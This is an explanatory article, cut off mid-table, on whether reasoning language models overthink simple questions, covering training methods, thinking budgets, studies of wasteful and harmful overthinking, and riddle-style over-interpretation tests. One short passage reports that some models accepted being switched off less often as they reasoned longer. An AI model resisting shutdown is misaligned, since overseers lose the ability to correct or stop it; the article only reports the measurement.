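# Do language models overthink simple questions as people do? Surprise, wrong answers and trust in model reasoning

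## How language models answer, and where reasoning comes in

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs trained to predict the next piece of text and then trained further to answer questions. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes at great length. Researchers call this overthinking when the reasoning doesn't help or makes the answer worse. People also use the word more loosely, for when a chatbot misses the obvious meaning of an easy question.

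One such question is whether any mammoths were still alive in December. When users asked for a one-word answer, chatbots often said yes. The blogger Scott Alexander listed this in *Links For October 2025* (2025) as a surprising failure, since language models are usually good at filling in what a speaker leaves unsaid, and any person would take "December" to mean last December. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, gives results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that answers without reasoning first. Its most probable reply to both the mammoth question and the question in the post's title was "Yes", and its top replies to questions of this kind usually had a probability close to 100%.

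GPT-4.1 answered yes without writing any reasoning, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote several paragraphs and also answered yes. Is this overthinking? Is it the kind of mistake a person makes? And should it change how much anyone trusts the same models on questions whose answers are hard to check?

The failure is odd given what else these systems can do. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that one of its models scored well above the average human entrant in a mathematics competition and also did very well in coding competitions. Models have improved since then, but unevenly. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers an international assessment from that year, lists mathematics and programming among the areas of greatest progress, and counting objects among the simple tasks at which models still fail.

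### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. The list for Qwen3, a family of freely downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 151,669 entries, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Byte-pair encoding produces the list by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the neighbouring pair that occurs most often. Common words therefore tend to get their own token, while rare words are split into several.

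Given some text, the model computes a score for every token on the list, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the mammoth question only three tokens have scores high enough to matter: "Yes" with 4, "No" with 2 and "Unclear" with 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The program then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in these proportions. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. With random drawing, the model would answer "No" about one time in nine, so a single screenshot of a wrong answer is weak evidence of how often a model gives it.

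*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* argues that learning to predict the next word can produce knowledge. Its example is a doctor's note that begins "bat farmer presents with a cough and then" and leaves a blank. A crude model can fill in "fever" because "cough" and "fever" often occur near each other, but to keep getting more accurate, a model eventually needs some representation of the disease itself. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander argues that "next-token predictor" describes a model at only one level, and that at the same level people are predictors too, because they predict what they will sense next. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) takes the middle position that models trained only on next-token prediction can solve problems they cannot have memorised, but also fail at some that people find trivial.

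### Pre-training, later training and the habits they leave

In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. Qwen3's pre-training used about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. It began with over 30 trillion tokens of general text, moved on to about 5 trillion with a larger share of science, code and reasoning problems, and finished with long documents. The team used older Qwen models to write some of this text, including textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and code.

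A language model is more likely to reproduce text that occurs many times in its training data. The riddle "What has hands but cannot clap?" appears on many web pages, nearly always with the answer "a clock", and each copy makes the model more likely to give that answer after that wording. This helps when someone asks the riddle, but it can also lead the model to give the riddle's answer to a plain question that shares most of its words.

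The LessWrong post reports a few informal tests of such a habit. When asked whether the people ruling Germany on the 7th of December were Nazis, with no year given, GPT-4.1 put 100% on "yes". For the 12th, the figure fell to 20%. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, so the 7th is more closely tied to the Second World War than the 12th. The post leaves open whether the model in effect guesses that the user forgot to write 1941 or is simply pattern-matching. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, gave about 50% for both dates and much less for the 4th. In these tests, a detail with no bearing on the literal question changed the answer considerably, and the effect differed between the two models.

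After pre-training, a model only continues text, and it may well continue a question with more questions. Further training, called post-training, makes it answer. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the last stage of post-training for the larger Qwen3 models, the scores covered more than 20 kinds of task, including following a user's instructions about length and format.

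### Direct answers and chains of thought

A direct answer is one that a model gives without writing intermediate steps. A chain of thought consists of the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. The model generates both by predicting one token at a time, but after a chain of thought it conditions its answer on those steps as well as the question. Given a question $q$, a model answering directly draws its answer $a$ from $P(a \mid q)$. With a chain of thought, it first draws the chain $c$ from $P(c \mid q)$ and then draws $a$ from $P(a \mid q, c)$.

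To answer 17 × 24 directly, a model has to produce 408 straight from the question. With a chain of thought, it can write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then the sum, and each step is easier to predict than the whole answer at once. But wrong steps also become input for what follows. Once a chain of thought includes the claim that the user means any December in history, "yes" is the natural answer to the mammoth question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning went roughly like that.

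At first, users had to ask a model to write out its working. Adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to a question improved results on complex tasks. A reasoning model is a language model whose later training makes it write a long chain of thought without being asked.

### Rewarding right answers

*DeepSeek-R1* describes one way of training such a model. DeepSeek's researchers trained one version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying only reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model. For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 attempts, each with reasoning followed by an answer. To reward correct answers, a program checked them against the known solution or ran the code against test cases. A second reward was for putting the reasoning between the right markers, and neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

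The training then compares each attempt with the others in its group. If attempt $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

and the procedure makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less so, while further terms keep each change small. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and, leaving the format reward aside, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every attempt equals the mean and the rewards carry no signal. The same holds if all 16 are right. A question easy enough for the model to get right every time therefore gives this reward no way to favour the shorter attempts over the longer ones.

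During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, and both length and accuracy jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens. At one point the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often in its reasoning, as it broke off and went over earlier steps again. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a separate study of these models' written reasoning, also treats "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs that a model is reconsidering what it has written. Because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, DeepSeek gave the released model, DeepSeek-R1, extra stages of training, including worked examples in a conversational style and a reward for keeping to one language.

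DeepSeek takes the longer reasoning as evidence that the model taught itself better strategies. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the work for the journal *Nature*, is more doubtful. He points out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* that the training rewards every token on the way to a correct answer, including dead ends and tangents. He thinks it strange to reward only the outcome and then suppose that the model has learned something about the process. His objection doesn't apply to the large gain in accuracy, but it does mean that the training doesn't penalize a pointless detour before a right answer, up to the length limit. However, DeepSeek's researchers observed that their model writes more for complex problems and less for easy ones.

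Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, survey research on how these models work and describe fine-tuning on examples followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant training method. They report that studies disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. Some find that the original model solves as many problems as the reasoning model if given enough tries, so reinforcement learning mostly makes the model give on its first try an answer it could already reach. Others find that the reasoning model reaches solutions the original model never produced. They also list overthinking among the unintended effects of this training, along with invented facts and chains of thought that do not match the model's internal computation.

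The choice of training problems may also matter. For the first stage of reasoning training, the Qwen Team removed every question that an older model could answer correctly without a chain of thought, to keep only problems that needed deeper reasoning. For the reinforcement learning stage that followed, it collected 3,995 problems that were as challenging as possible while still learnable. Those two stages therefore trained Qwen3 to reason at length almost entirely on hard questions. This is a plausible reason why a model might treat a trivial sum as difficult, though the team does not connect it with overthinking.

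### Thinking modes and reasoning budgets

Thinking mode is a setting that turns the chain of thought on or off in the same model. A reasoning budget limits how many tokens the chain of thought can use. *HRBench* (2026), which compares methods for switching between modes, treats the two as versions of one control. That control can be a choice between thinking and not thinking, or a budget anywhere from zero to some maximum.

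In Qwen3, thinking is on by default, and a short flag in the user's message turns it off. The model learned to skip thinking from examples in which an empty reasoning section was followed directly by the answer. If the reasoning reaches the limit set by the thinking budget, the software stops it and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the solution must come now. The model then answers from whatever it has written so far. The Qwen Team did not train the model to work from unfinished reasoning; the ability appeared once the model had learned both modes. *Mid-Think* (2026) found that a small set of trigger tokens largely governs the switch in models of this kind, which suggests that the two modes are more like learned styles of continuing a text than separate faculties.

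These settings let researchers test whether reasoning helps by asking the same model the same question with and without it, or by stopping it at different points, though such comparisons can mislead. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that also take images and video, cut each chain of thought after 0, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and measured the answer probabilities at that point. Several models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video with a budget of zero in thinking mode than with thinking turned off, although they wrote no reasoning in either case. *DART* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding when a model should reason, warns that under a tight limit a model can run out of tokens before it has stated a complete answer, so its score reflects the cut-off rather than the reasoning.

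Ordinary users often do not know which setting they have. Anthropic's developer guide, *Steering thinking*, describes thinking in its Claude models as adaptive, meaning that the user can set a level of effort and the model determines for each request whether to reason and for how long. According to *Adaptive thinking*, a guide from the cloud provider AWS, Claude almost always reasons at the default level. For Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning stays on when the setting is left out and turns off only with an explicit instruction to disable it.

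## What overthinking means and when it costs accuracy

A chain of thought can run too long whether the user or the model sets its length. But "overthinking" covers different failures, and a test that detects a lot of one may detect little of another.

### Waste, harm and over-interpretation

Wasteful overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer, without changing it. Harmful overthinking is further reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, make both measurable. They divide a chain of thought into steps 1 to $N$ and have the model answer at once after every step. This produces a series of answers $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_N$, where $a_0$ comes before any reasoning and $a_N$ is the final answer. If $y$ is the right answer, the model first has it after step

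$$\tau = \min\{\, i : a_i = y \,\}$$

The reasoning after step $\tau$ is wasteful if $a_N = y$ and harmful if $a_N \neq y$. By this measure, a model that never reaches the right answer does not overthink, no matter how long its reasoning is.

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) includes a division problem that shows wasteful overthinking. Microsoft's Phi-4, which has no special training in reasoning, solved it in 47 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained further on long chains of thought, used 1,456 tokens to reach the same answer and checked it three times. Caldarella and colleagues give an example of harmful overthinking, in which a model was asked what would happen in a food chain if the gulls disappeared. It first answered correctly that the krill would decrease, but it kept reasoning and changed its answer to herring, although by its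 own explanation the herring would increase.

A model over-interprets a plain question when it reads it as if it contained a hidden trick or special meaning, however long it then reasons. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote several hundred questions that invite this for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. One describes a room of *n* people with a 50.7% chance that at least two of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but the wording recalls the birthday paradox, the surprising fact that 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. Models often remarked on the resemblance and then started calculating probabilities.

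Each failure can occur without the others. In the division problem, the model read the question correctly and kept its right answer, so the only fault was waste. In the food-chain problem, the model changed a right answer to a wrong one with no sign that it had looked for a trick. A model that mistakes the question about rooms for the birthday paradox at its first step never has a right answer to abandon. Over-interpretation can also happen without a chain of thought. GPT-4.1's immediate "Yes" to the mammoth question may be an example, although we can't tell from one word how the model read the question.

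A single attempt can involve waste or harm, but not both, because the final answer is either right or wrong. Over-interpretation can occur with either. A model might work through the birthday calculation and still answer "one", or it might reach that answer early and then abandon it for something more elaborate.

### Measuring excess by length and by utility

A simple measure of overthinking compares lengths. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, start with the questions that a model already answers correctly with thinking turned off. If $C$ is the set of these questions, the overthinking is the extra text that the same model writes on them with thinking turned on:

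$$E = \sum_{q \in C} \big( L_{\text{on}}(q) - L_{\text{off}}(q) \big)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the model's output. The measure is easy to apply, but it counts all the extra text on these questions as unnecessary. It also leaves out every other question, including those the model gets wrong after writing thousands of words.

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a second definition, based on utility, which here means the accuracy that each further piece of reasoning buys. If accuracy rises from $A_1$ to $A_2$ as the reasoning grows from $T_1$ to $T_2$, the marginal return is

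$$\frac{A_2 - A_1}{T_2 - T_1}$$

and overthinking is any reasoning after the point where this return falls below a chosen threshold $\varepsilon$. The following table shows how this works for an imaginary model, with invented accuracies.

| Reasoning budget (tokens) | Accuracy | Gain per 100 further tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | – |
| 250 | 82% | 4.8 points |
| 500 | 88% | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.4 points |
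| 2,000 | 90.5% | 0.05 points |
| 4,000 | 89% | −0.075 points |

With a threshold of 1 point per 100 tokens, this model should stop at 500 tokens, since the next 500 add only 0.4 points per 100. With a threshold of 0.1 it should stop at 1,000, and with a threshold of zero at 2,000, where accuracy peaks. Choosing the threshold $\varepsilon$ means deciding how much computing time a point of accuracy is worth. If the model always used 4,000 tokens, the length-based measure would instead count 4,000 tokens of overthinking on each of the 70% of questions the model could answer without reasoning, and none on the other 30%.

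Average accuracy also doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction. Between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, the imaginary model's accuracy falls by 1.5 points, or 15 questions in 1,000. Perhaps 15 right answers turned wrong, or perhaps 100 did while 85 wrong answers turned right. Researchers have to compare the answers to each question at both lengths to tell which happened.

### Waste on simple problems

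*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) credits *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Xingyu Chen and colleagues, December 2024) with first documenting overthinking. Chen's group found that models like OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, used far more tokens on simple arithmetic than ordinary models did, with almost no gain in accuracy. They counted every token after the first correct answer as overthinking.

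Srivastava and colleagues extended this to 53 models and 14 basic tasks, such as adding, sorting or finding the median of a list. A program generated new problems, with numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 and mostly lists of 8 to 64 numbers, so that models could not have memorised the answers. Srivastava and colleagues write in their introduction that reasoning models averaged about 6,780 tokens per answer, against 378 for standard models. In the detailed results, however, these figures belong to a single pair of models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 6,781 tokens and got 69.5% of the problems right, while Phi-4 averaged 379 and got 78.9% right.

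In other pairs from the same results, the model that wrote more was more accurate. Phi-4-mini got 54.6% right with 292 tokens, and its reasoning version got 70.2% right with 3,172. Qwen2.5-14B, which does not reason at length, got 63.7% right with 260 tokens, while Qwen3-14B got 86.5% right with 3,608. On basic arithmetic, then, a tenfold increase in length may come with much better or clearly worse results, but these comparisons can't isolate the effect of longer reasoning because the models in each pair also differ in their training.

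Models with adjustable reasoning effort allow a cleaner comparison because the model stays the same, and in the three tested here, extra reasoning added almost no accuracy. OpenAI's o3 got 97% right at low, medium and high effort, though it wrote about 8% more tokens at the higher settings. GPT-5 got 97% right at medium and high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 92% right with thinking turned off, 93% at best with it on, and 92% at the largest thinking budget.

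The group also read about 5,000 responses by hand to see how the model used its tokens. In most of the long ones, the model repeatedly checked a finished result, contradicted itself and started over, or explored something irrelevant. In fewer than 2%, it failed to stop, for instance by repeating one character. In about 11%, the length was useful because the model had broken the problem into steps that a reader could check.

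Zhang and colleagues ran 14 models on simple questions, which they define as those a bright middle school student could solve. Thinking made the models five to twenty times slower, and the researchers report little or no improvement. Their figures for the largest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, are more favourable to thinking than that summary.

| Task | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Words, off | Words, on |
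|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems, grade 1 | 97.4% | 100% | 47 | 320 |
| Word problems, grade 5 | 76.0% | 90.4% | 127 | 702 |
| GSM8K (harder school word problems) | 74.8% | 91.5% | 118 | 1,022 |
| Date arithmetic, level 1 | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 | 261 |
| Date arithmetic, level 3 | 32.2% | 52.5% | 309 | 2,486 |
| Date arithmetic, level 5 | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 | 3,336 |

On the easiest problems, thinking added hundreds of words and raised accuracy by two or three points. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy by almost 17 points, although the researchers estimate that about 80% of the extra computation produced no measurable gain. From level 3 on, the date problems require counting over hundreds or thousands of days with leap years, and thinking raised accuracy by 20 to 37 points. The paper's title presents finding the date 1,000 days later as a simple question, but it seems to belong with these harder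 problems because it takes many steps to answer, even though it is short and easy to understand.

The lengths in the table also show that the model does not always answer directly with thinking off. A 309-word reply to a date question presumably includes some working. The comparison is then between short and long reasoning, so it probably understates how much the model gains from reasoning over answering directly.

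*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested easier material. Part of the benchmark consists of simple questions from 72 fields, such as how many centimetres long a 1-metre steel rod is. On these, Qwen3 models used between 1,373 and 1,632 thinking tokens per question on average, and Magistral Small, from the French company Mistral, used 3,303. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-OSS-120B used 235 and 154. To penalise unnecessary thinking, the benchmark gives a right answer less credit the more thinking tokens it took, down to zero at 1,000. A right answer after 250 tokens earns three quarters of a point. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B answered 98.1% of the simple questions correctly but scored only 16.3 out of 100 on this measure.

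Some of this length seems to come from superficial features of the question. Models reasoned much longer when the answer was a number, even if the question only asked for a fact. Qwen3 models wrote about 42 more tokens for each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question. Telling them not to overthink cut their reasoning on simple questions by 23% without changing accuracy, so at least that much of the text was unnecessary.

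### Where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

It is harder to show that reasoning lowers accuracy. Hard questions lead to both long chains of thought and wrong answers, so length and error would be correlated even if reasoning always helped. Zhou and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, competition and school mathematics problems without setting how long its responses should be. It got 71.9% right when it wrote fewer than 4,000 tokens and 44.7% right when it wrote more than 12,000. They take this as a sign of overthinking, but most of the long chains came from hard problems, and that difficulty alone could explain the drop in accuracy.

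Researchers can remove this confound by holding the question fixed. They can vary the model's reasoning budget, compare several attempts, or cut a single chain of thought at different points.

Gema and colleagues used the first two designs. In the first, they asked the model to reason within a stated budget, from no thinking up to thousands of tokens, with prompts such as "think harder". In the second, they mentioned no budget, collected five attempts at each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. They compared accuracy across the ranks, so every question counted equally at each length rank. The second design has its own weakness, because an attempt may be long as a result of the model going wrong early and trying to recover, rather than wrong as a result of being long.

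Their simplest task is counting. Each prompt starts with a short statement, for example that you have an apple and an orange, and ends by asking how many fruits you have. In between are one to five distractors, either statements about probabilities and other numbers or pieces of program code. The answer is always 2. With little or no reasoning, models were almost perfect on the version with numbers. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its accuracy on that version fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With code as the distraction, it fell to about 80%. These drops occurred when the researchers set the reasoning budget, so the longer reasoning probably caused Claude's errors.

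The effect on DeepSeek-R1 is larger but harder to interpret. With five numerical distractors, its accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest attempts to 30% in its longest. The researchers did not see this collapse when they set the reasoning budget. Longer reasoning may hurt R1 only when the model chooses the length, or R1's long attempts may mostly have been ones that had already gone wrong. On the numerical version, OpenAI's o3 held steady under set budgets and declined slightly when it chose its own length. With code as the distractor and a set budget, it improved as it reasoned more.

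The researchers also read the chains of thought. A model typically started with the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer at some point, and then returned to the details. It tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. This helps on most mathematics problems, since textbook exercises seldom include numbers that the solution does not need.

On the questions that imitate famous paradoxes, such as the one about rooms, Claude Opus 4 and R1 again got worse with longer reasoning. o3 had trouble too, but under set budgets it did better when the researchers added more distractors. They think the extra sentences made the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 was less likely to apply the well-known solution and more likely to answer the question. If they are right, o3's mistakes on these questions came more from over-interpretation than from long reasoning.

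Two further tasks involve no trick. In one, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours are the best guide, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. Claude Opus 4 relied on them when it did not reason, but with more reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, while other models gave mixed results. Showing the models 8 or 16 other students with their grades largely removed the effect. The other task was solving logic puzzles, such as working out from clues who lives in which house. When models chose how long to reason, Opus 4, o3 and R1 were all less accurate on longer attempts. When the reasoning budget was set for them, the accuracy of Opus 4 and o3 varied irregularly with length.

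Longer reasoning can also change answers to questions that have no correct answer. When asked about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it in 60% of its replies when it reasoned least and in 47% when it reasoned most. For o3, the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning lowers accuracy on hard problems. They gave DeepSeek-R1-32B and another open model, s1-32B, 60 problems from the AIME, a school mathematics competition, and raised the token budget from 500 to 16,000 in steps of 500. If a model began to finish before reaching the budget, the software added "Wait" to make it continue. When the model reached the budget, the software forced an answer. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. For s1-32B, it rose from 24.8% to 47.6%, then slipped to 45.8%. On GPQA Diamond,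 a set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1-32B peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and ended at 53.1%.

These are large gains followed by small losses. On 60 problems, 0.9 points is about half a problem. The researchers also counted how often answers flipped between right and wrong, and concluded that harmful flips outnumber helpful ones after about 7,000 tokens. Their counts can't be correct as described. Between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens they list 142 flips to a right answer and 31 to a wrong one, which would be a net gain of 111 right answers on 60 problems. From 8,000 tokens on, the counts imply a net loss, yet the reported accuracy is slightly higher at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000. The study is therefore better evidence that the benefit of reasoning levels off than that reasoning becomes harmful at a precise point.

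Its results on a broader set of mathematics problems suggest that this levelling off depends on difficulty. The best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest. The researchers also read 80 cases in which a right answer turned wrong. In about two thirds, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected its right answer. In a fifth, it tried another valid method but made a mistake. In the rest, the text became repetitive and incoherent. The word "Wait" that the software inserted may have prompted some of this reconsideration.

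Caldarella and colleagues report much larger losses because they measure something different. They cut each chain of thought after every step, added a sentence in which the model states that it suddenly has the answer, and recorded the resulting answer. They tested five models that reason about images, and two that they gave only text, Qwen3 and InternS1. Qwen3 got 37.0% of the GPQA questions right with no reasoning and 55.8% with its full chain of thought. If it had always stopped at the first step where it had the right answer, it would have got 77.9%. On AIME problems, the three figures were 25.0%, 58.3% and 91.7%.

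The gap between the last two figures is the rate of harmful overthinking. On GPQA, Qwen3 reached the right answer and then lost it on 22.1% of the questions, which is the difference between 77.9% and 55.8%. But nobody can stop a model at its first right answer without knowing the right answer. Some of those early answers may also be luck. GPQA questions have four options, and Qwen3 took about 125 steps per question on average, so a model that wavers between the options will probably land on the right one at some step. A lucky right answer is less likely on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, though a model may still mention the right number without good grounds.

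The researchers also tried a rule that needs no answer key, which stops the model once its answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. For the image models, this lowered average accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3% when the number was five and to 63.2% when it was two. It also cut the reasoning by roughly half or more. So even after an answer seemed settled, further reasoning corrected slightly more wrong answers than it introduced.

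In a similar experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of stopping early depended on the model. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide chains of thought on the level 3 date problems into sub-thoughts, each ending in an answer, and tracked accuracy from one sub-thought to the next. Qwen3-235B-A22B tended to try many alternatives and abandon earlier results. It was 63.3% accurate when stopped after the eighth sub-thought, and 52.9% accurate when it ran to the end. Qwen3-32B approached the right answer gradually and then checked it repeatedly, and stopping it at the same point made almost no difference (84.8% against 83.8%). The researchers chose the cut-off by looking at results on the same problems, which may exaggerate the benefit of stopping early.

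They then tried a rule that could work in practice, which stops the model after it confirms its answer twice in a row. The larger model kept most of its improvement, scoring 62.2% with half as much text. The smaller one fell to 68.9%. Requiring three confirmations brought it back to 80.2%, still below its normal result, so some of the checking that the larger model could skip was useful to the smaller one.

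### Why other tests find little harm

Aggarwal and colleagues found only limited evidence that thinking significantly lowers accuracy on their simple questions. Turning thinking on in five Qwen3 models changed their average accuracy by between −0.1 and +3.7 points, and the smallest model gained most. The largest loss on any type of question was 1.1 points, for Qwen3-235B-A22B on multiple choice. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.3% with thinking on.

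They did find individual cases of harm. To rule out chance, they collected 128 responses from each model and looked only at questions where the difference was statistically reliable. Asked which pop star is known for "Thank U, Next", a model named Ariana Grande several times in its chain of thought, doubted it each time, and finally answered Lady Gaga. In another chain of thought, the model first identified the ozone layer as the part of the atmosphere that protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation, then reasoned that it is not strictly one of the atmosphere's layers and answered "stratosphere". The answer key counts this as wrong, though a lenient examiner might accept it.

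The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Aggarwal and colleagues compare total accuracy, so a right answer lost through thinking cancels out a wrong one corrected by it. Caldarella and colleagues count every right answer that a model had and then lost, regardless of how many wrong ones it corrected. The same model can show both effects. On GPQA, Qwen3's chain of thought raised overall accuracy by almost 19 points, even though the model lost a right answer on 22% of the questions. Someone deciding whether to turn thinking on needs the change in total accuracy. The share of lost answers shows how much better the model could do if it stopped thinking at the right time.

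The choice of questions matters at least as much. For the general part of their simple set, Aggarwal and colleagues had Llama-4-Maverick, a model from Meta, write the questions and reference answers. They then kept a question only if the same model gave the reference answer eight times out of eight. This removes unclear and misleading questions, which are probably the ones where long reasoning is most likely to go wrong. Models already got about 96% right without thinking, so accuracy had plenty of room to fall, and the small losses are evidence that thinking seldom causes wrong answers to plain, easy questions. The counting problems of Gema and colleagues are just as easy, but they surround the question with material that suggests a harder one. The same researchers found that longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, including one that adds irrelevant sentences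 to school word problems. Neither ease nor irrelevant text is enough by itself to cause the harm, and the distraction may have to look like a problem to solve.

The results also vary with the model. On basic arithmetic, o3 did equally well at every level of effort, while the larger Phi-4 reasoning models did worse than plain Phi-4. On the counting task, o3 was steadier than Claude Opus 4 and R1. Opus 4 came out a few weeks after o3, so newer models are not always steadier. How a company trains a model to reason may matter more than when. Even the studies from 2026 tested reasoning models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect could be quite different in later models.

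Answer format may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. Caldarella and colleagues looked at questions that image models solved at some point, and found harmful overthinking in 24% of those with free-form answers and 11% of those with multiple choice. A fixed list of options may keep a model from drifting, because it can check its answer against the list. But in the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, thinking helped all five Qwen3 models on questions with numerical answers, and the largest loss was on multiple choice. Neither study put the same questions in both formats, so the free-form questions may have been harder than the multiple-choice ones in the first study and easier in the second.

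## Plain questions written to look like riddles

An altered riddle is a well-known riddle with a few words changed so that the plain answer is correct. Altered riddles are useful for studying over-interpretation because a model can answer them wrongly in a single sentence, without any long reasoning that could explain the error.

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, and the reader has to explain how this is possible. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation because Monday comes one night after Sunday. Anyone who still brings up the horse's name is answering the old riddle instead of the altered one.

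In another riddle, a father and son are in a car crash. The father dies, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is "my son". The surgeon is his mother, and the riddle catches people who assume that surgeons are men. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison, who posts as simonw (2025), gave Claude Sonnet 4 a version with an "emphatically male" surgeon "who is also the boy's father", and asked how this was possible. The model answered that the boy most likely had two fathers and that the other had died in the crash, though Willison hadn't mentioned a crash. When he asked why the surgeon couldn't just be the boy's dad, the model agreed at once and wrote that it had been trying to solve a puzzle "that wasn't really there". Its first reply took 220 tokens, about the length of the visible text, so it had not written a long chain of thought first.

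### Thirty riddles and their plain versions

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and altered each one, keeping its structure and approximate length. For example, "What do you call a fly without wings?" (a walk) became a question about a fly with wings (a fly). In another riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket too. In the altered version, only five people take an egg.

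Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, with every question in a separate conversation. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers also recruited 100 adults through Princeton University. Each person answered six questions on paper with no time limit. Three were genuine riddles and three were altered ones, in random order.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
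|---|---|---|
| Models: correct | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People: correct | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Models: looked for a trick | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People: looked for a trick | 63.3% | 11.6% |

Across both kinds of question, the models got 67.9% right and the people 65.8%, so overall scores alone would have hidden the difference. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick. People tended to make the opposite mistake, and 57.6% of their errors on genuine riddles came from taking the question literally. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' responses and judged whether the model had looked for a trick in each. A human coder checked 240 of the responses and mostly agreed.

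Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro probably reasoned before answering, although Fascendini and colleagues state that no response used thinking mode. The researchers turned thinking off for Qwen3.5 because its responses with thinking kept exceeding a time limit, but they used default settings for the Gemini models. According to Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*, users cannot turn thinking off for either model, and 3.1 Pro thinks at the "high" level by default. These errors are therefore not necessarily all over-interpretation without long reasoning. The finding holds without the two Gemini models, with average accuracy of about 82% on genuine riddles and 46% on altered ones.

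The next table gives the results for each model. The last column comes from a memorization test, in which the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word.

| Model | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Riddles continued almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
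| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
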